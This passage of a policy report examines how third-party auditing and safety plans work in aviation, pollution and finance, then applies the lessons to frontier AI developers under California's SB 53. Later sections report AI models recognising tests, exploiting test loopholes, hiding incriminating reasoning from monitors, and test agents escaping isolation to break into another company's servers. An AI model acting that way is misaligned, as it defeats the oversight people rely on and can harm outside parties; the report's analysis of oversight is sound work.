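Part of the problem at the FAA was that its engineers did not fully understand MCAS, because Boeing had played it down and the agency had delegated much of the work on it. The committee called this "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). FAA specialists did find other hazards in Boeing aircraft, but in two cases their managers sided with Boeing against them. After the first MAX crash, the FAA's own analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more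 fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

More training would have helped the FAA's engineers with MCAS, but not the representatives who already knew about the simulator test or the specialists whose managers overruled them.

### When planning rules suit a risk

Governments kept requiring safety plans after these disasters. The United States responded to Deepwater Horizon by requiring offshore operators to adopt a safety management system and have independent auditors review it, according to *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020). Britain had already made safety cases compulsory offshore after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

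One reason to keep requiring safety plans is that the alternatives can be worse. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) distinguish three points at which a regulator can step in. It can tell firms what equipment or methods to use, limit the harm they cause, or make them plan. Prescribing equipment or methods works well if firms are similar and their technology is stable. Limiting harm works well if officials can measure the harm cheaply. Planning rules make most sense when neither condition holds, because the firms then know much more than the government about where the dangers are.

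Frontier AI fits that description quite well. Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe the way an inspector measures smoke from a chimney, and a list of required safeguards might be out of date within a year. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues for regulating AI this way.

Even when a risk suits planning rules, Coglianese and Lazer also ask whether the firm benefits from making a plan and whether it benefits from carrying the plan out. The answers determine what the government has to enforce.

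| **Does planning pay for the firm?** | **Does carrying out the plan pay?** | **What the government must enforce** | **Example** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing; voluntary guidance may be enough | A European scheme for environmental management that firms choose to join |
| No | Yes | Planning | A Massachusetts law that makes firms look for ways to use fewer toxic chemicals |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan, with enough openness to see what the firm found | A firm that looks for savings and finds a way to cut pollution that would cost it money |
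| No | No | Both | Food safety plans in meat plants |

They think the last row is probably the most common. It is also the most demanding, because officials have to judge both the planning and what the firm does afterwards.

Enforcing only the second step can backfire, as in one of their examples. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million. The firm will plan if planning costs less than the expected saving of $100,000. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a measure that helps only the public, and that the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million on it. The expected value of planning falls to minus $100,000, so the firm would rather not plan. An AI developer has the same reason to avoid a test that might force it to delay a product. A law that makes developers act on dangerous results therefore also has to make them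 run good tests, and somebody has to be able to judge whether the tests are good.

American food inspectors ran into this difficulty in the late 1990s. New rules required meat and poultry plants to identify the points where contamination could occur, set limits for each and monitor them. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every plant, but they had spent their careers inspecting carcasses by sight and smell. Coglianese and Lazer report that these inspectors could judge whether a plant was carrying out its plan, but not whether the plan was well designed. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44 of them, mostly because the plant had not analysed its hazards fully. Two of the department's largest offices expected to need up to five more years to review all their plants' plans.

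Even so, the meat apparently got safer. Salmonella prevalence fell by about 10% to 60% from levels before the rules, depending on the product. There was no comparison group, so something else may have caused part of the fall. The department had also set limits on salmonella and tested for it. A plant with a poor plan could fail those tests even if no one noticed the plan's flaws, so it had a separate reason to improve.

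### Pollution plans without a judge

The best evidence that planning rules work comes from toxic chemicals. In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted rules that made manufacturers study their use of these chemicals and plan how to reduce it. The plans could receive little outside scrutiny. In Massachusetts, a state-authorised planner had to certify each plan but could be one of the firm's own employees, and the plans were confidential. Firms also did not have to carry them out. Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey in which about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified.

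In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) used the states' decisions as a natural experiment. She tracked just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared changes at those covered by the rules with changes at those that were not. This is much better than looking only at Massachusetts, where releases fell sharply in the 1990s, because releases also fell in nearby states with no such law.

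Plants covered by the rules cut their toxic releases more than other plants did, and were more likely to change their production to create less waste. According to later summaries of the study, the extra reduction was about 30% and faded after roughly six years. That pattern would make sense if plants found the cheap improvements in their first round of planning and found less to improve in later rounds.

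There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. States chose whether to adopt the rules, and those that did may have differed in other ways. Plants also reported their own releases, and only had to report a chemical if they used more than a certain amount, so a plant that dropped just below the threshold could disappear from the data while still polluting. A related paper, described in Stavins and Miller's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (2004), estimated that this could account for up to 40% of the recorded decline in Massachusetts.

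Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, found a smaller effect. They studied nearly 6,500 plants that had to report every year from 1988 to 2003, and estimated that state pollution-prevention programmes cut releases by 11% to 15%. These programmes also included technical advice, grants and awards, so the study does not isolate the effect of planning. Filing fees and penalties for failing to report changed how much plants released, but only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor, which fits the argument about evaluators.

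The studies suggest that a required plan can be more than symbolic even when no skilled outsider judges it. Thousands of plants seem to have changed what they did, though nobody outside checked whether their plans were any good. The likely explanation, in the second row of the table, is that toxic chemicals cost money to buy and dispose of, so a firm required to look for ways to use less will sometimes find one that pays for itself.

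A narrower version of the argument still holds, which is that an outside judge matters most where following a good plan would cost the company money and nobody can easily measure the results. Some parts of an AI safety plan don't fit that description. A developer that studies how thieves might steal its model weights has a strong reason to fix the weaknesses it finds, since the weights are among its most valuable property. A promise to hold back a profitable model for three months while biologists test its safeguards does fit. The record of the plants Bennear studied gives little reason to expect a company to keep that sort of promise without supervision, or to make it in the first place.

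### How far the comparisons hold

Disaster inquiries give too gloomy a picture of safety plans because they leave out emergencies that never became disasters. Suppose 200 of an industry's 1,000 plans are worthless and ten sites have an emergency in a given year. On average, eight of those sites will have a good plan, which may prevent a disaster, and two will have a worthless one. Those two will get nearly all the publicity.

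However, bad plans can go unnoticed. Four other oil companies had much the same plan as BP, and the public found out only because BP's well blew out. Most of the 44 meat plants with significant violations had not caused any poisonings that investigators could trace. A lack of known accidents is therefore weak evidence either way, and inquiries are better at showing how plans fail than how often they do.

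The FAA was already delegating work to manufacturers' employees during the decades in which American air travel became extremely safe. Delegation may or may not have contributed to that improvement, but two crashes are too few to show that it usually fails.

The pollution studies have a different limitation when applied to AI. Plants reported their releases in pounds every year, so managers could see whether their changes were working and researchers could compare thousands of sites. A developer trying to prevent a catastrophe has no such annual figure. If the chance of a catastrophe were 20% a year, three years without one would still be slightly more likely than not. At 2% a year, even 30 quiet years would be more likely than not, which is why the Nimrod's long service should have reassured people less than it did. AI developers also replace their models every few months, so a good safety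 record may come mostly from models no longer in use.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that in older industries, too, there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that the nature of the risk makes such evidence hard to produce. Most practitioners think safety cases are effective, which is some evidence, but most of the people who worked on the Nimrod aircraft also thought it was safe.

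Near misses can fill some of the gap if somebody takes them seriously. In November 2004, nearly two years before the fatal fire, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". AI developers can count how often testers get past their safeguards, or how often a monitor misses something it should catch. These figures are useful, but they measure the safeguards only against attacks that someone has already thought of.

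AI regulators have an easier job in one respect, because the rules cover so few companies that a small team of specialists could read every plan in full. The Department of Agriculture needed years to review the plans from thousands of plants. But with so few companies to regulate, officials may come to depend on them, as the FAA did on Boeing. Requiring approval before release, as drug regulation does, would not remove that danger by itself. MMS approved BP's spill plan in advance, and the FAA approved the MAX in advance too.

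## Do pay and career prospects change what inspectors report?

Pay can change inspectors' reports a great deal. In the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report an illegal reading as legal when factories no longer chose and paid them, and a sample of their work was rechecked. Career prospects have less predictable effects. American patent examiners were lenient towards law firms that later hired them, but government lawyers who left for firms that defend companies against the financial regulator had been tougher than their colleagues.

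Comparisons of inspectors who did similar work under different incentives are better evidence than disaster inquiries of whether pay and career prospects change what inspectors report. An inquiry can't establish, for example, what QinetiQ would have written about the Nimrod for a client other than the Ministry of Defence team.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

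The system's rules required auditors to have scientific qualifications and be recertified every two years, barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off firms that filed false reports. Even so, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all thought the results were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

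Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a reformed system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half the plants to the reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old one.

Under the reform, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient one. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the cost of the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.

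In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, without changing average pay. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. A reading just under the limit presumably attracts less attention from the regulator than one over it, and inventing one presumably costs less than documenting a very low reading.

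Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The reform cut this to about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more violations at plants under the new one, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest or more skilful firms.

The plants responded as well. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. Almost all of the difference came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This pattern matches how the regulator enforced the limits. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

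The pollution result is less secure than the result on false reports. It depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old system. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, but capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimated effect. In addition, about three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, and the reform did not noticeably change that share.

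### Which change made the difference?

The trial can't show which change mattered most, because every reformed plant got all of them. There were too few plants to test each change separately.

Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been drifting down, but it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, with no similar jump at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, though something else could have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old system after one of their clients had recently been back-checked.

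Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have done much, since an auditor could take the money and report as before. They also expect random assignment and checks on auditors' work to be more effective together. A plant can still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody checks the work. When plants choose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in business, even if the work is checked.

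The earlier condition for an auditor to report a fault, q × L > F, helps explain why combining central payment with back-checks is powerful. Payment from a central pool brings F, the fees an auditor gives up by being honest, close to zero. Back-checks raise q, the chance of exposure, which grows quickly with the number of false reports. An auditor who falsified ten visits, each with a one-in-five chance of a back-check, would have an 89% chance of having at least one checked.

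### Who pays for bond ratings and factory audits

A change in who paid the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) allowed a comparison almost as clean as an experiment. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. S&P originally charged investors for its ratings, but in July 1974 it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier.

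*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P started charging issuers, its ratings were lower than Moody's, but afterwards they rose until the difference disappeared. Moody's charged issuers throughout, so a change in the economy that affected both agencies' ratings can't explain why S&P's caught up.

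S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a category, which saved an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. The rise appeared only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This pattern is more persuasive than the average rise, because a general change in S&P's methods should have raised its other ratings too. The comparison doesn't show which ratings were more accurate, though, and S&P may have been too harsh before 1974.

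Rating agencies paid by investors aren't necessarily neutral either. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that one such agency, Egan-Jones, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors must hold more capital against bonds with poor ratings, so a generous rating lets them hold less capital against a high-yield bond. A central pool avoids this problem only if whoever runs it wants accurate reports.

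Factory audits provide evidence about skill as well as pay. Clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to look for problems such as child labour and blocked fire exits at their suppliers. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all carried out by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. They compared different audits of the same factory, so that lasting differences between factories would not affect the results.

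The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit. They recorded 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. More experienced teams recorded more violations, although each extra year of experience added less than the one before. Teams that included women recorded 6% to 7% more than all-male teams.

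Training in auditing was also associated with more reported violations, about 0.14 more for each extra in-house course taken by the team's best-trained member. On these estimates, four more courses would roughly offset the effect of having the factory pay for the audit. Graduate degrees made no measurable difference, so training in auditing seems to matter more than general education, at least among auditors who nearly all had a first degree.

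The company did not assign auditors at random, but it told Short and colleagues that it chose teams mainly by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader. A bigger weakness is that nobody checked the audits for accuracy, so a longer list of violations may come from a more careful auditor or a pettier one. Even the best teams may have missed serious dangers. Short and colleagues mention a factory in Pakistan that won a certificate for its working conditions in 2012. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked emergency exits.

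### Officials who may want another job

Many government inspectors later go to work for the firms they inspected, or for those firms' lawyers. People call this the revolving door.

Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether inventions deserve patents. Inventors usually hire law firms to argue their case, and these firms also recruit examiners, often at much higher salaries. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched just over a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to those examiners' later employers. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. The lower figure adjusts for how generous each examiner was and how often each firm succeeded. The office allocates applications roughly at random within each technical field, so examiners could not pick easy cases from a favourite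 firm.

An examiner might still have admired a firm's work, and for that reason both approved its applications and joined it. Tabakovic and Wollmann looked for patterns that admiration would not explain:

- Examiners who later left were also lenient towards other firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer, where they might have hoped to find work.
- The leniency towards future employers averaged about 16 percentage points in years of strong job growth and 7 in weak years.
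- Examiners who later left granted more patents to firms near the universities where they had studied, which are also places where they tended to find jobs. Examiners who stayed at the office did not.

Together these findings make a good case that the prospect of a job affected examiners' decisions. The favoured patents also seem to have been worse, since later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often. This could happen without a secret deal, because an examiner who hopes to apply to a firm may prefer not to annoy it.

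Evidence from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main American financial regulator, suggests the opposite. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them later joined private law firms. If they had been lenient with companies to win those jobs, their cases should have had milder outcomes.

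SEC lawyers who later joined firms with a lot of SEC defence work had obtained tougher outcomes than their colleagues. Lawyers whose new firms were at the 75th percentile on the researchers' measure of specialisation had obtained 28% higher damages than those whose firms were at the median. Their cases were also about 7% more likely to involve criminal proceedings, and about 7% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive. Firms that defend companies against the SEC want people who know how it builds a case, and a strong enforcement record is evidence of that knowledge.

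On some measures, however, enforcement was weaker among lawyers based in Washington, who had easier access to senior officials, and among those who joined firms with many former SEC staff. In those cases, law firms may have valued a recruit's contacts more than their skill in court.

### Why both findings can be true

The two studies made different comparisons, and the officials they studied worked under different conditions.

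| | **Patent examiners** | **SEC lawyers** |
|---|---|---|
| **What the researchers compared** | How an examiner treated a future employer and how the same examiner treated other firms | The cases of lawyers who left for private firms and the cases of their colleagues |
| **Who else takes part in a decision** | A busy supervisor, who usually approves it | Often other SEC lawyers, and a federal judge |
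| **What a possible employer can see** | The examiner's name on letters about the firm's own applications | Public records of the charges and penalties |

An official can be strict in general and lenient towards one firm. Suppose an SEC lawyer wins 30% more than colleagues in nine cases, but 50% less in a tenth, against a client of the firm the lawyer hopes to join. The lawyer's average is still 22% higher than the colleagues', so a study of averages would miss the leniency. Tabakovic and Wollmann found a similar pattern among patent examiners. Judging by citations, examiners who later left made somewhat better decisions than their colleagues overall, but not when a future or possible employer was involved.

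That may not be the whole explanation, because deHaan and colleagues also mostly found no leniency towards law firms that had worked alongside the future employer. Working conditions probably matter too. An SEC lawyer can impress defence firms across the country by winning a large case in public, whereas an examiner who rejects weak applications gets little publicity, and the firm that filed them knows who rejected them.

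The SEC study's data also leave out any lawyer who did a future employer a favour by dropping a case early, because the SEC does not publish the names of companies that it investigated but never charged. Similarly, an official who reads a weak safety plan and decides not to object may leave no record.

Neither study supports a simple ban on officials moving to industry. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), an overview of the research, also finds that whether such moves do more good or harm varies by agency. A ban could make it harder to recruit skilled people and might remove a reason for them to work hard. The patent results suggest the narrower remedy of keeping officials off cases that involve firms they may soon ask for a job. That is difficult in an industry with only a few large employers.

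### What carries over to AI safety plans

In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported differently depending on who chose them, who paid them and whether anyone checked their reports. This is the easiest lesson from Gujarat to apply to AI, because a legislature could change all three conditions for auditors of AI developers without knowing much about AI.

Back-checks are harder to transfer to AI safety plans. A second team with the same equipment can measure the amount of a chemical in a plant's wastewater and see whether the first team reported it correctly. A second team could check some parts of a safety plan the same way, by looking up whether a committee met before a release or rerunning a fixed test on the same version of a model. But a higher score from the second team would not prove that the first lied, since the first may only have given the model fewer attempts.

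A second opinion is still useful in an adequacy check, but honest experts may disagree, so a mismatch doesn't show that anyone was dishonest. Paying a bonus for agreement, as the researchers did in Gujarat, could then backfire. Evaluators who knew that the back-checkers usually approved plans would earn most by approving them too.

Back-checking a sample of audits also works less well when there are few AI developers. If six developers each had one audit a year, a 20% sample would cover about one of them, and an auditor with a single client would have a four-in-five chance of escaping a check. It may be better to back-check all six, which would be feasible if enough qualified people were available. A shortage of qualified people would also weaken random assignment, which does little good if only two or three teams can do the work.

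Duflo and colleagues note that annual rotation may not suit complex audits, because a new auditor needs time to learn a client's books. An AI evaluator would also need time to learn a developer's systems. Short and colleagues found that auditors who were familiar with a client reported 4% fewer violations, which is a small difference. Assignments of two or three years, with someone other than the developer choosing the evaluator, look like a reasonable compromise.

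Honest reports also need somebody to act on them. In the year before the trial, Gujarat's regulator had cut off utilities to about one in ten of the plants studied, and the plants most likely to face that penalty were the ones that reduced their pollution. If an auditor reported that a developer's plan was inadequate, California officials would have little to act on, because SB 53 sets no minimum standard for plans.

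## Can a reader tell whether today's AI safety plans are adequate?

A careful outsider can tell that most AI safety plans are vague, and can sometimes catch a company that seems to have broken its own plan. Judging whether a plan would work is much harder. No agreed test shows that a safeguard is good enough to keep a model under human control, so for the risk of losing control, even an expert with plenty of time may be able to tell whether a company followed its plan but not whether the plan is adequate.

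### Grading the plans

The most detailed grading comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the plans of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company looks for risks, how it measures them, what it does about them and who makes the decisions. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

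Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the researchers used a standard they call aspirational. A company that matched the best of its rivals on every criterion would have scored 54%. That figure is more informative because reaching it would require only what some AI company has already put in writing.

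Almost no company committed to looking for kinds of danger it had not already listed. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words like "severe" without defining them. On loss of control, most described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would apply.

Missing science explains only some of these gaps. A company that copied its rivals' best practices would score only 39% on measuring risk, which suggests that nobody in the industry knows how to do this well yet. The same company would score 75% on governance, where the median company scored 20%. The median score for having a senior risk officer was zero, although appointing one requires no scientific breakthrough.

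For the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to the treatment of whistleblowers. Overall, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For safety plans alone, the grades ran from B- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral. Mistral has signed the EU Code, so officials in Brussels may hold a plan that the graders have never seen. No company got more than a D+ for its preparations for AI that could threaten humanity as a whole.

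SaferAI and the index agree that Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead and that even they fall well short. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the index grades plans under the same four headings as SaferAI. The order of the lower-ranked companies depends on what the grader counts. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write the plan that came third.

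Both gradings rely heavily on what companies write about themselves. Stelling and colleagues read only the plans, and gave credit for making a commitment whether or not it was a good one. They acknowledge that a company could score well for danger thresholds set too high to catch anything. The scores also didn't measure whether a company kept its commitments. xAI, for example, committed to sharing test results but then released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. The index's graders also considered benchmark results and real incidents, but much of their evidence came from company publications and from a survey that five of the nine companies answered.

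An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-made content and worst on securing model weights. The poor result on weights is surprising because the weights are so valuable to the companies themselves. It may partly reflect a sensible reluctance to describe security in public, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is being secretive or careless.

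### What a reader can check

OpenAI published its official plan under SB 53, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. In it, OpenAI states that "Model weights are protected through encryption (at rest and in transit)". An auditor with access to the company's systems could confirm this fairly quickly, but a member of the public could not. OpenAI also promises to adapt its safeguards, "as appropriate, to mitigate systemic risks to acceptable levels". To check that, even the auditor would need to know what level is acceptable, and OpenAI doesn't specify one.

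OpenAI describes its tiers of danger concretely. A model reaches the top tier for hacking if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. But the section on safeguards does not tie particular measures to each tier, so a reader who knew a model's tier would still not know what OpenAI had promised to do about it.

Outsiders can check whether a company has kept to a precise limit if it also publishes the result. In August 2025, xAI set a limit using MASK, a test of how often a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise gives as true. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the company would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on this test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. Any reader could see that this score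 exceeded the limit and called for an explanation. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model built for coding.

A precise limit can still be a poor one. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking passed because it scored 49% on MASK, below the 50% limit. A reader can't judge whether that limit is sensible from the number alone, without knowing how MASK scores relate to the danger of losing control of a model in real use.

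### Looser promises and separate documents

In 2025 and 2026 several companies withdrew promises that would have been expensive to keep. Anthropic had promised in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds, but it dropped that promise from version 3.0 in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute says OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Some companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. For example, OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

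Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft plan of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded those thresholds, and in August it published a final plan that omitted them.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has defended changing it. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not think Anthropic gave in to that pressure, but it is much like the pressure that discouraged planning in Coglianese and Lazer's example. His point is a fair argument against strict promises that a company enforces on itself, and an equally good argument for having someone outside the company run the tests.

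Some revisions strengthened the plans. The index credits Google DeepMind with extending its plan to cover manipulation, misaligned models and internal use, and Anthropic with committing to outside audits. The plans have generally become longer and broader, but the promise to stop has weakened.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also separated their legal plans from their voluntary ones. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher calls it much thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. When OpenAI announced its Frontier Governance Framework, it said its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law.

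Companies have innocent reasons to write a separate document, since California and the EU define the risks differently from each other and from the companies. Still, the result is what one would expect if lawyers kept the boldest promises out of the version that a state can enforce. SaferAI's grades of 34% for Anthropic and 33% for OpenAI are also out of date, because they rate voluntary policies rather than the plans that now count under SB 53, and Anthropic has since replaced the version that SaferAI read.

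### What an expert can't test

A company can test whether its safeguards would stop a terrorist from using a model to make a weapon by hiring biologists and hackers to attack those safeguards. The testers may miss something, but they are trying to succeed, and the company can watch them work. Testing for loss of control is different because the possible adversary is the model itself, which may detect that it is being tested.

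The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. The news site Transformer reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra much harder to monitor than earlier models. Astra could alter its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information, and it was remarkably good at noticing when it was being tested.

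Invented figures can illustrate how much less a safety test reveals when models recognise it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model would evade its overseers if it could. A test exposes 80% of such models and never fails a harmless one. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 2%. Now suppose that 90% of the dangerous models the test would have exposed recognise it and behave well. The test then exposes only 8% of dangerous models, and a pass lowers the chance from 10% to just over 9%. The company can publish the same clean result in either case. To interpret that result, an expert would have to know how often models recognise the test, which is hard to measure in a model that can hide its reasoning.

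OpenAI's definitions run into this problem. In its plan, a model reaches the top tier for loss of control partly by being so stealthy that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out an attempt to escape human control. So if monitoring finds nothing, the model could be harmless or in the top tier. OpenAI calls most of these tiers "exploratory", which seems honest.

An expert can confirm which tests a company ran, on which version of the model and with what tools. An expert can also show that a plan is inadequate by breaking a safeguard or finding a danger that the tests would miss. However, nobody can yet certify that a plan for keeping control of a very capable model is good enough. An evaluator could still reject the worst plans, but a lack of objections to the rest would be little evidence that they are adequate.

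### Watchdogs and the first complaints under SB 53

Most public allegations that companies have broken their plans come from the Midas Project, the nonprofit that published Gallagher's article. In February 2026, it accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It did so again in September (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). It has also questioned whether Google followed its own plan.

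| **Release** | **What the company had promised** | **The Midas Project's objection** | **The company's answer** |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI, February 2026) | Safeguards against misaligned behaviour once a model reaches High for cybersecurity | The model reached High, and OpenAI apparently released it without them | They apply only if the model can also work alone for long periods; the wording was "ambiguous" |
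| Updated Gemini 3 Deep Think (Google, February 2026) | New evaluations after a "material increase in performance" | It scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, but Google published no new evaluations with it | The evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied; Google later added that it had run more, and that they showed the model was safe to launch |
| GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, June to September 2026) | An assessment of each model against risk tiers in four areas | OpenAI published no tier in any area, including loss of control | It is "confident" that it complies with SB 53 |

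The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex began over the wording of OpenAI's promise, which Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and other outside readers found unambiguous. But OpenAI also defended itself by claiming that the model could not work alone for long periods. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability, so it had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. Even checking whether OpenAI had complied would therefore have required someone to judge whether those tests were good enough.

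The outcome of the September complaint may also depend on wording. OpenAI says in its plan that it estimates risks with the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which could give it a defence.

In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026, neither complaint had led to an announced penalty under SB 53. California did sue OpenAI in November, but over a cyberattack. The first page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. (The unfair competition law can also cover breaches of other statutes.)

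In the terms of the earlier model, a watchdog is very likely to report a fault that it detects (r), because it gets results through publicity. It can detect faults (d) only in what companies publish. It also can't impose a sanction, so the expected penalty depends on how likely officials are to act on its report. Suppose a watchdog spots half of all broken promises and reports every one, and officials act on a fifth of the reports. At the maximum fine of $1 million, the expected fine for breaking a promise is $100,000, though bad publicity may cost the company more.

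A group that depends on publicity also has a reason to object too often. Nobody with authority has yet ruled on whether the Midas Project was right.

The cyberattack shows how much a watchdog can miss. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to California's complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the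 Hugging Face hack*).

No reader of OpenAI's published plan could have counted those incidents. An earlier draft of SB 53 might have given the public slightly more information. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that late amendments dropped the requirement for companies to publish their assessments of the risks from internal use.

### What employees can report

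Employees can see the tests and incidents that watchdogs can't, so SB 53 gives them some protection if they speak up. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that any employee may tell the authorities about a suspected breach of the law, such as a large developer breaking its own plan or misleading the public about it.

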